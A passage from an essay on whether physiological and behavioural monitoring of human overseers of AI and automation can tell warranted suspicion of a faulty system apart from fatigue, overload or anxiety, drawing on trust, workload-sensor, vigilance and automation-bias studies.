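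Another experiment found a similar gap between what people say about a machine and what they do with it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, people reported less trust in the AI's wrong recommendations than in its correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

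Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures of trust out of their study because they judged that these all track arousal, which reflects stress more than trust. Their view, coming from inside a military laboratory, supports premise 2, the doubt that instruments can pick out warranted suspicion. They did record heart activity and eye movements, but for later analysis of workload and perceived risk.

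The study also lists behaviours that an earlier review at the laboratory recommended as indicators of trust. One is "intervention", which it defines as overriding the automation or taking manual control, "even when the automation is accurate". It defines reliance as making no attempt to override, even when the automation makes mistakes. A log built on these definitions would score an overseer who stops a real error the same as one who interferes with a sound output. The study did not analyse interventions, but the definition matters for systems that turn behaviour into a trust score.

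### How monitoring could protect suspicion

If the air traffic controller from the earlier example were even busier, she would have no time to compare the assistant's forecast with the radar and would accept its proposals as they arrived. She wouldn't look closely enough to notice anything odd, so she would have no suspicion to report. A monitor that detected her overload could prompt somebody to help before a bad proposal got through.

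A fair amount of evidence suggests that people question automation less when they are busy or short of time. In the early complacency experiment, people missed the automation's failures only when they had other work to do. In the study by Calhoun and colleagues, students choosing convoy routes were slightly less suspicious when they were busier. Romeo and Conti report that earlier reviews identified overload as the main obstacle to checking automation. They also describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023), in which people who had less time for their final decision leaned more towards the AI's answer. People who had longer to study the problem before seeing that answer relied more on their own judgement.

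Monitoring might also catch complacency in people who are not overloaded. According to Gouraud and colleagues, operators look at the raw data less often when automation is running than when they work by hand. An eye tracker can record this. A supervisor who learned that nobody had looked at the radar picture for ten minutes would have a good reason to step in.

A high workload reading is hard to interpret because it can also come from someone who is checking carefully. Ranes and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues (2019) in which people reported more workload as they lost trust in unreliable automation.

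A powerful reply to the argument against monitoring is that some responses help whatever the cause of the reading. More time and a second controller would help both an overseer who has stopped checking and one who is in the middle of a difficult check. Even if premise 2 is true, monitoring that leads to these responses would not harm a suspicious overseer and would give an overloaded one a chance to become suspicious.

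In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice by making them think first, for example by asking for a decision before showing them the AI's suggestion. Participants found these versions more mentally demanding and liked them less. An organisation that wanted the lowest possible workload readings would therefore avoid a method that helps people catch errors.

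*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the findings on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. These experiments varied people's workload without using a monitor to respond to it. They show that overloaded people often check less, but whether detecting the overload would lead them to catch more faults is still untested.

### Call workers who overrode a wrong score

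People sometimes resist bad advice at work, even when resisting takes extra effort. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates the risk in each case from 1 to 20. The tool also marks the most serious cases for mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate one of them.

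The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong, partly because the software was reading zeros in place of real data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

The workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Later visits to families in that range supported their judgement. Social workers accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

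This is good evidence because the workers were making real decisions, and it would be unethical to show them false scores on purpose. But De-Arteaga and colleagues could only look back at the records, so they could not test why the workers did well. They counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated, which is not the same as being wrong about the child. Even when the mandatory mark was a mistake, most cases still went to investigation.

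The workers had advantages that many overseers of AI lack. They heard the call themselves and could open the family's original records, where the data were still correct. They had also made this kind of decision before the tool existed.

The workers may never have suspected that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they overrode it without knowing it was broken. They seem to have looked at the case and reached a different conclusion. This counts against premise 1, that warranted suspicion often shows up in the readings, because some good oversight may be ordinary, independent judgement, with nothing unusual for a sensor to detect. However, this is only a possibility, since nobody measured the workers' stress.

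De-Arteaga and colleagues also distinguish trusting a tool from following it. A worker may believe a high score and still decide against investigating because the county looked into the same family last month. In a log of overrides, that decision would look like distrust.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system misidentified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat these incidents as automation bias that the Army had built into its procedures.

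The Patriot could either fire by itself unless a person stopped it, or identify targets and leave the decision to fire to a person. Army guidance made the automatic mode the default because incoming ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Critics later said the crews' training had emphasised drills over judgement. The system had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, so crews had reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, a person had to approve the shot and did so against a wrongly identified target. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures and faulted the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software.

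*Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, points to an earlier cause, the way the military develops and buys software. Before the 2003 shootdowns, a Patriot computer had lost precision in tracking missiles after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Ding includes the 2003 shootdowns among the cases supporting his explanation. If it is right, much of what went wrong was determined before the crews started work, and monitoring them would have focused on the wrong part of the system.

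Kahn and colleagues contrast the Patriot with Aegis, a similar system used by the US Navy. The Navy gave more weight to human decisions and taught its sailors that parts of the system could fail. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian vessels, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending.

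The Vincennes is a natural example of people disregarding a machine that was right, but it is less clear that the crew distrusted it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* says that they did not seem to recognise the information, whereas *What is Human in Judgment?*, which shares an author with it, says that they rejected it. If they misread the display under extreme stress, this was not disuse, and a monitor that detected their stress might have been useful. But a Patriot crew expecting incoming missiles would probably have been stressed too, so the same stress reading could have come from a crew about to obey a faulty machine or from one about to contradict a correct one.

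### Miscalibrated against what?

Researchers often describe trusting too much and trusting too little as two forms of *miscalibration*, a mismatch between trust and how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers can usually apply these definitions even-handedly in an experiment because they know which advice was correct, but an overseer at work has to decide whether to accept advice before anyone knows if it is correct.

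The West Point experiment judged cadets' trust by two standards. The researchers told cadets either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being trained, but they made the advice right or wrong at random, so neither adviser was more accurate. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of cases after advice from the adviser described as well tested and in 4.6% after advice from the one described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this difference as a sign of good calibration, though it matched what the cadets had been told rather than the adviser's actual reliability. The cadets' trust was reasonable given that information, just as suspicion can be warranted when no fault turns up. When counting cases of automation bias, however, the researchers went by whether the advice was actually wrong.

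When nobody knows how reliable a machine is, too much checking and too much acceptance are not mirror images, because only checking produces evidence. Suppose an overseer has checked *n* outputs of a new system and found no faults. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the highest fault rate *p* that she still can't rule out is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an overseer checks 50 outputs and finds no faults, the fault rate could still be almost 6%. She needs about 300 checks without a fault to lower that upper limit to 1%, which is roughly the rate at which checking became worthwhile in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs. A colleague who accepts the same 300 outputs without checking them has a lighter workload that week but learns nothing about the system.

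Ranes and colleagues write that low trust in automation can raise people's workload by leading them to monitor it constantly and unnecessarily. Whether the monitoring is unnecessary depends on the fault rate, which the overseer is still finding out during those 300 checks. A manager who records her as trusting the machine too little is assuming the fault rate is low before she has found out whether it is.

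Some kinds of doubt are still unjustified. An overseer who rejects outputs without examining them learns as little as one who accepts them unexamined. The overseer also doesn't have to do all 300 checks herself if the developer or her colleagues can show her theirs. The case for checking every output weakens as clean results add up, though some checking will always make sense because reliability can change when the software or the traffic changes.

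## What workload and stress sensors measure

Whether a monitor could tell a careful overseer from an overwhelmed one depends on what its sensors measure and how its software was trained to interpret the readings. Military researchers have worked on both for decades. In 2004 a NATO research group published *Operator Functional State Assessment*, which covered ways to judge from people's bodies and behaviour whether they are still fit for their task. Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue* that the US Army now hopes to have aircraft automation that adjusts to such estimates.

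### From mental state to signal

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Large groups of nerve cells are active in rhythm, and software measures the strength of each rhythm. Workload research most often looks at theta (about 4 to 7 cycles per second) and alpha (about 8 to 12). When people work harder, theta usually gets stronger and alpha weaker.

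Each electrode picks up several parts of the brain at once, along with electrical noise from blinks, eye movements and muscles. Even a clean recording can be ambiguous. Dasari, Shou and Ding (2017), in *ICA-Derived EEG Correlates to Mental Fatigue, Effort, and Workload*, had ten people direct simulated air traffic for two hours and analysed the EEG of eight of them. They measured workload by the number of aircraft and effort by the number of mouse clicks. Theta and alpha activity varied with both, but it also rose with time on the task, so the researchers subtracted that trend before looking for the effects of workload. Because they measured effort by clicks, a controller who stopped clicking to study the radar would have registered as making less effort.

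Heart rate rises when the nervous system prepares the body for action. Mental effort and fear can both do this, and so can standing up, talking, heat or caffeine. *Heart rate variability* is the variation in the time between beats, and it tends to fall under mental load. A common measure is

RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between successive intervals)

If three successive intervals between heartbeats last 800, 850 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and −40, and the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD) is about 45 milliseconds. Breathing affects this figure because the heart speeds up slightly on each breath in. An air traffic controller who phones the neighbouring sector breathes differently while she talks, so her reading may change even if her workload doesn't.

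Skin conductance responds to emotion and effort, but also to a warm room, and it varies widely between people. In data from *Using Machine Learning to Train a Wearable Device* (2020), two people playing Sudoku had average skin conductances of 0.06 and 4.07 microsiemens, a nearly seventyfold difference.

Pupils widen under mental load and in dim light. Where people look depends on what they need to see, so gaze is the best of these signals for working out what someone is doing, but it does not show why. A controller might keep looking back at the assistant's panel because she doubts it, finds it confusing or knows it is about to update.

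The table shows how six signals usually respond to workload and fatigue, according to studies that Kelley and colleagues collected. The last column adds some common influences unrelated to either.

| Signal | High workload | Fatigue | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | rises | rises | movement, heat, caffeine |
| Heart rate variability | falls | falls | breathing, posture |
| Theta rhythm | stronger | stronger | eye movements |
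| Alpha rhythm | weaker | weaker | closing the eyes |
| Pupil width | increases | decreases | light |
| Blinking | less frequent | more frequent | dry air |

Only the pupils and blinking respond to workload and fatigue in opposite directions. Responses to workload and fatigue are also not dependable. Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, report that earlier studies found stronger alpha brain waves in sleepy drivers but weaker ones in sleepy pilots.

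### Eleven aviators awake for 34 hours

Most studies vary either workload or fatigue, but Kelley and colleagues varied both because a pilot can be tired and busy at the same time. They kept 11 Army helicopter pilots awake for 34 hours and tested them repeatedly on laboratory tasks and in a flight simulator. One pilot dropped out midway.

One of the tasks was the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), which NASA developed. It gives people the same four jobs that Ranes and colleagues gave their seventeen aviators. The researchers set the difficulty for each pilot individually. After each trial, the pilots filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with separate scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

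On the MATB, after setting aside variation explained by other factors, workload accounted for about 71% of the variation in the pilots' overall scores and 56% of the variation in their NASA-TLX workload ratings. Of eleven physiological measures, only heart rate variability and alpha brain activity at the back of the head responded to workload, which accounted for about 6% and 12% of their variation, respectively. On a memory task and in the flight simulator, no physiological measure showed an overall effect of workload.

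Lack of sleep had much clearer effects. The pilots' pupils narrowed on all five tasks where the researchers measured them, by 0.3 to 0.4 millimetres on the MATB. Their heart rate fell by about 7 beats per minute, whereas the earlier studies would suggest a rise. It was lowest after about 21 hours awake and higher in the next session, when the pilots had been awake even longer. The body clock probably contributed to this, since the low point came at around five in the morning.

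These results suggest that workload is hard to measure from bodily signals, but the sample was small, and the researchers averaged the signals over whole tasks or stretches of flight, which could have hidden short responses. They plan to analyse moment-to-moment changes. They also think the simulated flights may have been too easy.

For overseers, the more important gap in the study's scope is specificity. A measure is specific if it responds to the state it is meant to detect and to little else. Kelley and colleagues write that "specificity has yet to be fully examined for any of these measures". Without specificity, a monitor can detect every change in a controller and still misidentify the cause.

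### How a workload classifier is trained

A monitoring system usually feeds its signals into a *classifier*, a program that learns from examples how to sort readings into categories. To build one, researchers first produce the state they want to detect, for example by giving volunteers an easy and a hard version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) while recording their heart rate and pupils. They cut the recordings into short stretches, calculate features of each one, such as average pupil width, and label it, for example as "low workload" or "high workload". The program then searches for combinations of features that separate the labels. Finally, the researchers test it on recordings they did not use for training.

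The labels determine what the classifier can learn, and researchers can choose them in several ways. The simplest is to label by task difficulty. Kriklenko and Kovaleva (2026), in *Machine Learning Classification of Physiological Dynamics During Standardized Task-Demand Transitions*, recorded the pulse, skin conductance and breathing of 69 volunteers as they read text the right way up and then upside down, and made simple and then complex movements with their weaker hand. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the simple stages from the complex ones. These labels are unambiguous, but a volunteer who found upside-down text easy would still count as an example of complex work.

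Another option is a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, which measures how hard each person found the task but not why. A controller who had just caught the assistant in a mistake and one who was losing track of her traffic could both truthfully report high mental demand, effort and frustration.

Kamrud and colleagues criticise an earlier fatigue detector because its labels came from the conditions of the experiment and not from any decline in the participants' performance. They label by performance instead, with a score that combines accuracy and speed:

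score = standardised accuracy − standardised response time

A score that falls during the session indicates declining vigilance. This works well for the tasks studied, in which people had to spot a rare shape or a pair of aircraft on a collision course, but it would work badly for an overseer who slows down to investigate a machine. If her responses become one standard deviation slower and her accuracy stays the same, her score drops by one point. Catching a few more faults would barely raise it, because faults are too rare to affect her overall accuracy much.

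None of these methods produces the label "noticed a fault in the machine". A classifier trained on "low workload" and "high workload" has to choose one of the two for every overseer, so it will probably group a controller who suspects a fault with the volunteers whose readings most resemble hers. "High workload" may well be correct, but it becomes a problem if whoever uses the output assumes it means she needs less involvement with the assistant.

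Researchers could add the missing label by staging faults, as Hirshfield's team did to train a model to recognise suspicion of a human partner. But they would have to know when each person noticed the fault, or people who missed it would be labelled as suspicious. They would also need correct outputs that people had good reason to doubt, or the training data would contain no examples of justified suspicion that turned out to be wrong.

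### How accurate classifiers are

A classifier is most accurate when its test resembles its training. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (2026), a systematic review, describes a classifier that estimated workload and stress from the EEG recordings of 18 people. It was right 77.5% of the time about workload and 84.1% of the time about stress. The researchers who built it used transfer learning, which adapts what a model has learned from one set of data to another.

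The review also covers a more ambitious system that estimated five states at once: cognitive load, distraction, urgency, mind wandering and interference. It used two kinds of brain sensor as well as gaze, breathing and skin conductance, and allowed for interactions between the states. Its accuracy across different people was still modest. The system did not estimate doubt about the machine, and it might well classify a controller's worry about a forecast as "urgency" or "cognitive load".

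In another experiment in the review, brain activity measured with near-infrared light rose with workload up to a point and then declined. A moderate reading could therefore come from someone who is coping well or someone who has passed their limit.

A monitor for a real control room would have to work on people and tasks that were not in its training data. In a 2021 study, Kamrud and colleagues trained EEG models on two vigilance tasks and tested them on a third, with new people. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 64%. (Balanced accuracy averages how often a model is right about people whose vigilance has declined and how often it is right about everyone else, so guessing would give 50%.) It did better than chance for 9 of the 14 people. EEG therefore carries some information about vigilance that holds across people and tasks, but a model that is wrong about a third of the time is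 a poor basis for judging any individual. Newer models may do better.

One way to handle differences between people is to fit a model to each person. Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge (2025) explored this in *One size does not fit all*, using heart activity and pupil data. They used support vector machines, which draw a boundary between categories of data, because these models' decisions are relatively easy to audit. In a workplace, each overseer would have to provide labelled recordings before monitoring could start, and the organisation would need to decide which of her working hours counted as normal.

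### Sensors in the control room and the cockpit

STRESS, a European project within the air traffic research programme SESAR, developed physiological measures for controllers who work with advanced automation. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the project validated measures of vigilance, attention, stress, workload and cognitive control in realistic operational settings. Cognitive control is roughly how far a person is acting deliberately instead of out of habit.

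Separate scores for vigilance, attention and deliberate control are a better basis for interpreting an overseer than a single strain score. An exhausted controller should score low on vigilance, while one investigating a forecast should score high on all three. If the measures work as intended, this combination would count against premise 2, that instruments cannot single out warranted suspicion. However, a controller solving an ordinary but difficult traffic problem would probably produce the same combination, as would one carefully investigating a forecast she has no good reason to doubt.

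Conditions in real aircraft are harder on sensors. *Physiological and Subjective Responses of Pilots during Advanced Air Mobility Flight Testing* (Monk, Fettrow and colleagues, 2024) describes NASA test flights in which two helicopters flew planned conflicts with each other. Automated systems on one helicopter proposed ways to avoid the other and sometimes carried them out without asking the pilot. The pilot wore a heart monitor, eye-tracking glasses and a forehead sensor that measured brain activity with near-infrared light. After each encounter, the pilot rated workload and the roughness of the ride on scales from 1 to 10.

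Heart rate had almost no correlation with the workload pilots reported (0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). It was more closely related to how rough the ride was, rising by about 5 beats per minute during encounters that pilots rated as rough and falling slightly during smooth ones. Brain activity did not rise with reported workload either, and pupils tended to be narrower when pilots reported a higher workload.

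These results are weak evidence that the sensors cannot measure workload in flight. Only a couple of pilots took part, and they never rated their workload above 7. The researchers also averaged most signals over periods that could last more than two minutes, while the stressful moments may have lasted about 15 seconds. But the study does show that something outside the task can easily affect a heart monitor.

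Pilots rated the ride as rougher when the automation manoeuvred without their permission than when they flew the manoeuvre themselves, 5.8 on average compared with 4.0. Monk and colleagues think the reasons include larger changes in speed and the unpredictability of automation acting on its own. A faster pulse on a rough ride might therefore reflect the shaking, unease about what the machine was doing, or both. Unease is the less likely explanation because heart rate did not differ significantly with the level of automation, but nobody asked the pilots whether they felt uneasy.

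In some scenarios the system gave no audible alerts, so one pilot looked at its tablet more often and for longer than usual to avoid missing a change. This was a sensible way to make up for the missing alerts, but the eye-tracking data alone could have been misread as a sign of distrust, or of neglect of the other instruments.

### What a high reading can tell a supervisor

*Bayes' rule* can be used to work out what a supervisor should conclude from a reading. It multiplies how likely each cause was beforehand by how often that cause produces the reading, and then divides by the total for all the causes:

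P(cause | reading) = P(cause) × P(reading | cause) ÷ P(reading)

The numbers in this example are made up. Before any reading, there is a 5% chance that the air traffic controller is impaired by fatigue or overload, a 1% chance that she has noticed a real fault in the assistant, and a 94% chance of neither. For simplicity, the example assumes she can't be both impaired and right about a fault. The chance of a high-arousal reading is 80% if she is impaired or has noticed a fault, and 5% otherwise.

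The wristband then gives a high reading. Multiplying gives 0.040 for impairment, 0.008 for a fault and 0.047 for neither, which add up to 0.095. The chance that she is impaired is now 0.040 ÷ 0.095, or about 42%. The chance that she has noticed a fault is about 8%, and the chance of neither is about 50%.

Half of all high readings therefore come from controllers who are fine, because they far outnumber the others, even though the sensor gives a false alarm for only one in twenty of them. A high reading makes impairment and a fault each eight times as likely, so the odds between them remain five to one in favor of impairment. A supervisor who sees only the reading will rightly consider impairment more likely, and will be wrong about every controller who has found a fault.

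Suppose the supervisor also knows that the controller has just rejected two of the assistant's outputs and opened the raw data, and that an impaired controller would do this 10% of the time, one who has noticed a fault 70% of the time, and any other controller 5% of the time. If the behaviour and the arousal reading are independent once the cause is known, the supervisor can multiply by these probabilities as well.

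| Possible cause | Before any reading | After the high reading | After her behaviour too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 5% | 42% | 33% |
| Noticed a real fault | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| Neither | 94% | 50% | 20% |

A real fault is now the most likely explanation. The sensor contributed by making "neither" less likely, but only her behaviour changed the odds between impairment and a fault, by a factor of seven.

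The conclusion depends on that factor, which is an assumption. Exhausted people might also reject outputs and open files, perhaps because they have lost track of what they were doing. If impaired controllers did so 35% of the time, impairment would still be the most likely cause, at 64%, compared with 26% for a real fault. An organisation would need to study how its own tired overseers behave before relying on context in this way.

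### Whether more sensors would settle it

Supporters of monitoring reasonably argue that no serious system would rely on a wristband alone. Kelley and colleagues conclude that a monitor will need several sensors because any one signal can be ambiguous. If a raised pulse comes with wide pupils and few blinks, sleepiness is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose the controller in the example also has a sensor for impairment, which correctly classifies 64% of impaired controllers and 64% of unimpaired ones, the accuracy Kamrud and colleagues measured on new people and a new task. If it detects no impairment, the odds of impairment against a fault drop from 5 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1. With 90% accuracy, a fault would become almost twice as likely as impairment. Accurate enough sensors could therefore undermine premise 2, at least for impairment.

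However, 90% is hard to reach, and the calculation assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently. Two sensors that both respond to arousal will tend to be wrong about the same people. The second sensor would also have to be right that often about people investigating a machine, but researchers have mostly tested such sensors on rested, tired or busy volunteers.

More equipment also means more ways to lose data. The NASA team obtained heart rate for 64 encounters, brain activity for 39 and eye tracking for 23. Power cords came loose, the forehead sensor slipped, and one pilot could not wear the eye tracker over prescription glasses. The researchers could compare brain activity with eye tracking in a quarter of the encounters at most. A monitor that relies on every signal to resolve an ambiguity would often be missing some of them.

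A personal baseline, which compares each person with their own usual level, removes the seventyfold difference in skin conductance between the two Sudoku players, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone responds to a task in the same direction. In the same data, one person's heart rate averaged 85 beats per minute during Sudoku and 90 while sitting and doing nothing, although the researchers had expected Sudoku to be the most demanding activity. A model fitted to that person could learn the pattern. But a baseline shows only that someone differs from their usual state, which happens both when a controller is worn out and when they have just found a fault.

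Several researchers recommend adding information about the task to the sensor data. The 2026 review suggests this for recognising several states at once. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data* (2022), a study of people piloting drone swarms, makes a similar case because some physiological signals are poor at identifying a cause. Its examples of task information include how much is on the screen and how much time remains. Such indicators would help a monitor rule out traffic, which was light, as the cause of the controller's racing pulse. To connect the pulse with the forecast, the monitor would also need data on what the assistant had predicted and how fast the second aircraft was actually moving.

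## Telling vigilance apart from anxiety

An organisation that monitors its overseers might want to help the anxious ones and leave the attentive ones alone. Anxiety is unpleasant apprehension about an uncertain threat, and vigilance is a matter of attention. They are easy to define separately but harder to tell apart in a control room, because watching for rare faults is itself stressful. A vigilant overseer will often show signs of strain even when nothing worries her.

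### Why watching is stressful

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed then-recent research in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* and concluded that vigilance tasks are mentally demanding and stressful. Psychologists had long thought these tasks were undemanding, and that people missed signals because they had too little to do and their arousal dropped.

Part of the evidence comes from *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003), in which 64 students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. A picture of a part flashed up every three seconds, and one part in twenty was damaged. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for each good part and held back for damaged ones, a routine that an earlier research group had devised to make the job mindless. If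 people miss signals because they are working mindlessly, the second version should have felt easier.

Detections fell over time in both versions of the task, and both groups rated their workload near the top of the scale. They also finished more distressed and less engaged than the norm for a large British sample. Thoughts about how well they were doing troubled them more at the end than at the start. A comparison group who sorted playing cards reported much less workload and distress, but they worked for only four minutes, so the length of the task may explain some of the difference.

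The cause of the lapses affects what managers can do about them. If people simply stopped paying attention, Grier and colleagues write, managers could try little except full automation or "drastic punitive action". If the effort wears people down, managers can make signals easier to see, give feedback and let people control more of the task.

Measurements of blood flow in the brain also suggest that watching takes effort. In *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009) describe experiments that tracked this blood flow with ultrasound. In tasks of half an hour or more, blood flow slowed as detections fell. It stayed steady in people who looked at the same display with nothing to detect, so the slowing came from the work and not from sitting still. But in a 12-minute task, detections fell while blood flow did not, so a monitoring system that relied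 on blood flow would have missed the drop in detections.

In one of these experiments, people watched simulated air traffic for 40 minutes and looked for aircraft on a collision course. Some of them heard a recorded voice that told them to look when a conflict was about to appear. The voice was right 100%, 80% or 40% of the time, depending on the group. Performance held steady only in the group whose voice was always right. The others still had to watch continuously in case the voice was wrong. Someone overseeing an AI assistant that is usually right has to keep watching for much the same reason.

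According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, vigilance does not always decline in this way, and the decline may be clearer in group averages than in individuals. Real oversight could also be less tiring than looking for damaged parts, because it is more varied, but more stressful, because more depends on it.

### Engagement, distress and worry

Calling all of this "stress" hides some differences that matter for detection. Matthews, Warm and Smith (2017), in *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources*, describe people's state during a task along three dimensions, which a questionnaire estimates before and after the work:

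- *Task engagement* combines energy, motivation and concentration. When it is low, people feel tired, apathetic and easily distracted.
- *Distress* combines tension, unpleasant mood and a sense of having little confidence or control.
- *Worry* combines intrusive thoughts, preoccupation with oneself and low self-esteem.

What people usually call anxiety is spread across distress and worry. An overseer can score high on both and still be fully engaged.

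In the first of two studies, 220 students completed two 12-minute tasks spotting slightly longer lines. Their engagement fell by about one standard deviation and their distress rose by about half of one, while their worry hardly changed. More engaged students detected more of the longer lines, with correlations of about 0.2. This held even for engagement measured before the tasks, so students reporting low engagement because they had done badly can't alone explain the link.

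A correlation of 0.22 is too weak to predict much about any one person. If engagement and detection both follow bell curves, the more engaged of two randomly chosen people would detect more signals only about 57% of the time.

The second study tested 204 people twice, the second time when 96 of them had a cold. Those with colds were less engaged and detected fewer signals, and their lower engagement could statistically explain the whole drop in detection. Matthews and colleagues think ratings of engagement could help in monitoring operators, alongside objective measures. They also note that vigilance seems more closely tied to feeling energetic than to feeling tense. Heart rate and skin conductance, which many wearable devices record, don't reliably correlate with vigilance.

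For an overseer, these findings suggest that engagement matters more than calm. When the air traffic controller in the earlier example notices that the assistant's forecast is wrong, she may become tense and feel less in control, which would raise her distress score. Her concentration may also rise, but a single stress score could hide that.

Even low engagement can be a misleading sign of poor vigilance. In a small study of 29 people, Mouloua, Helton and colleagues (*Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks*, 2024) found that those with more self-control were better at telling signals from other events when the events came at irregular intervals. The same people also tended to become less engaged during that task.

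### What anxiety does to attention

*Attentional control theory* is an account of how anxiety affects thinking. Eysenck, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *A neurocognitive account of attentional control theory*, restate it and review the evidence from brain imaging. The theory distinguishes *effectiveness*, which is how well a person performs, from *efficiency*, which is how well they perform for the effort they spend:

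efficiency = performance ÷ effort

Anxious people's worries compete for their attention. According to the theory, they find it harder to ignore distractions and switch between tasks, but often make up for this by trying harder. Suppose two controllers each catch nine out of ten faults, but one uses 60 units of effort and the other uses 80. The second is less efficient and will probably have a higher workload reading, but she protects the aircraft just as well.

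Pooled results from many experiments broadly support this. Anxiety reduced efficiency but not effectiveness, and it did more harm when the mental load was high. So an anxious overseer may cope well on a quiet shift but have no spare capacity when traffic builds up. That is a good reason to pay attention to her reading.

Eysenck and colleagues concede that little evidence supports one of the theory's assumptions, that anxious people rely more on a brain network that reacts to whatever stands out. They also describe the older notion of efficiency as "nebulously defined". Most of the research is on people who are anxious by temperament, and a controller made anxious by a bad forecast may respond differently.

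If an eye tracker shows that a person looked at a worrying aircraft for a long time, that is poor evidence of anxiety. Many psychologists also believe that anxious people's attention gets stuck on threats, but Watson, Pearson and Le Pelley (2025), in *Isolating delayed attentional disengagement from biased orienting to signals of threat*, found that most recent studies had not measured this properly. In the usable data, from 759 people, anxious participants were somewhat slower to look away from threatening images. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept only studies that could rule out the possibility that people briefly freeze when they see a threat.

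There is better evidence that anxious people interpret ambiguous information negatively. *Interpretation Biases in Anxiety*, a meta-analysis of 295 samples, found a medium-sized link between anxiety and negative interpretation (0.48 standard deviations). An anxious overseer may therefore need less evidence to decide that an odd output is faulty, although this research did not test people supervising machines.

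### Challenge and threat

Another approach distinguishes good stress from bad. In the 1990s, the psychologists Jim Blascovich and Joe Tomaka proposed that people facing a difficult task weigh its demands against their resources. They respond with *challenge* if they feel able to cope and with *threat* if they don't. A monitor that could separate these responses might leave a challenged overseer alone and offer help to a threatened one.

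The heart beats faster in both states. In a challenge response it also pumps more blood per minute and the blood vessels relax. In a threat response, the output of blood changes little and the vessels stay as they were or tighten. Researchers estimate how tight the vessels are from

resistance = average blood pressure ÷ blood pumped per minute

Suppose two controllers start with an average blood pressure of 90 and a cardiac output of 5 litres a minute, which makes their resistance 18. Both notice a problem, and their pulses rise from 70 to 85. One controller's pressure rises to 93 and her output to 6.2 litres, so her resistance falls to 15. The other's pressure rises to 100 while her output stays at 5 litres, so her resistance rises to 20. A wristband that records only pulse would show the same reading for both.

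The two patterns have replicated fairly well. *Physiological Indices of Challenge and Threat* (Wormwood and colleagues, 2019) used software to look for groupings in two large datasets and found both patterns in each, along with a sizeable third group whose bodies barely responded. The link with performance is weaker. *Successful Performance and Cardiovascular Markers of Challenge and Threat* (Behnke and Kaczmarek, 2018) pooled studies of about 1,000 people and found that those who showed a challenge response did only slightly better.

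Even a perfect measure of stress would not show who was monitoring the AI properly. An overseer who trusts a faulty assistant may feel able to cope. Another may have found the fault but have no authority to stop the assistant, and she may show a threat response because she correctly judges that she lacks the resources to deal with it.

### What brain and eye monitors can separate

Some researchers try to measure vigilance directly. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) developed a vigilance index from EEG recordings. They began with 13 students who pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared, then tested professional air traffic controllers on simulated traffic based on data from Munich airport. The index distinguished high from low vigilance in the controllers with up to 84% accuracy.

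For each controller, the researchers trained the index on a 15-minute session, labelling the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. They also asked two questions about the traffic in the first five minutes to keep the controllers alert. But people may also be more nervous at the start of a session, especially when someone is questioning them. The index could therefore have learned to recognise a mixture of attention and nerves, and the experiment had no anxious but inattentive controllers to show whether it did.

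The researchers could compare the index with behaviour for the students, who reacted more slowly as it fell. The correlation was only −0.24, so the index accounted for about 6% of the variation in each student's speed.

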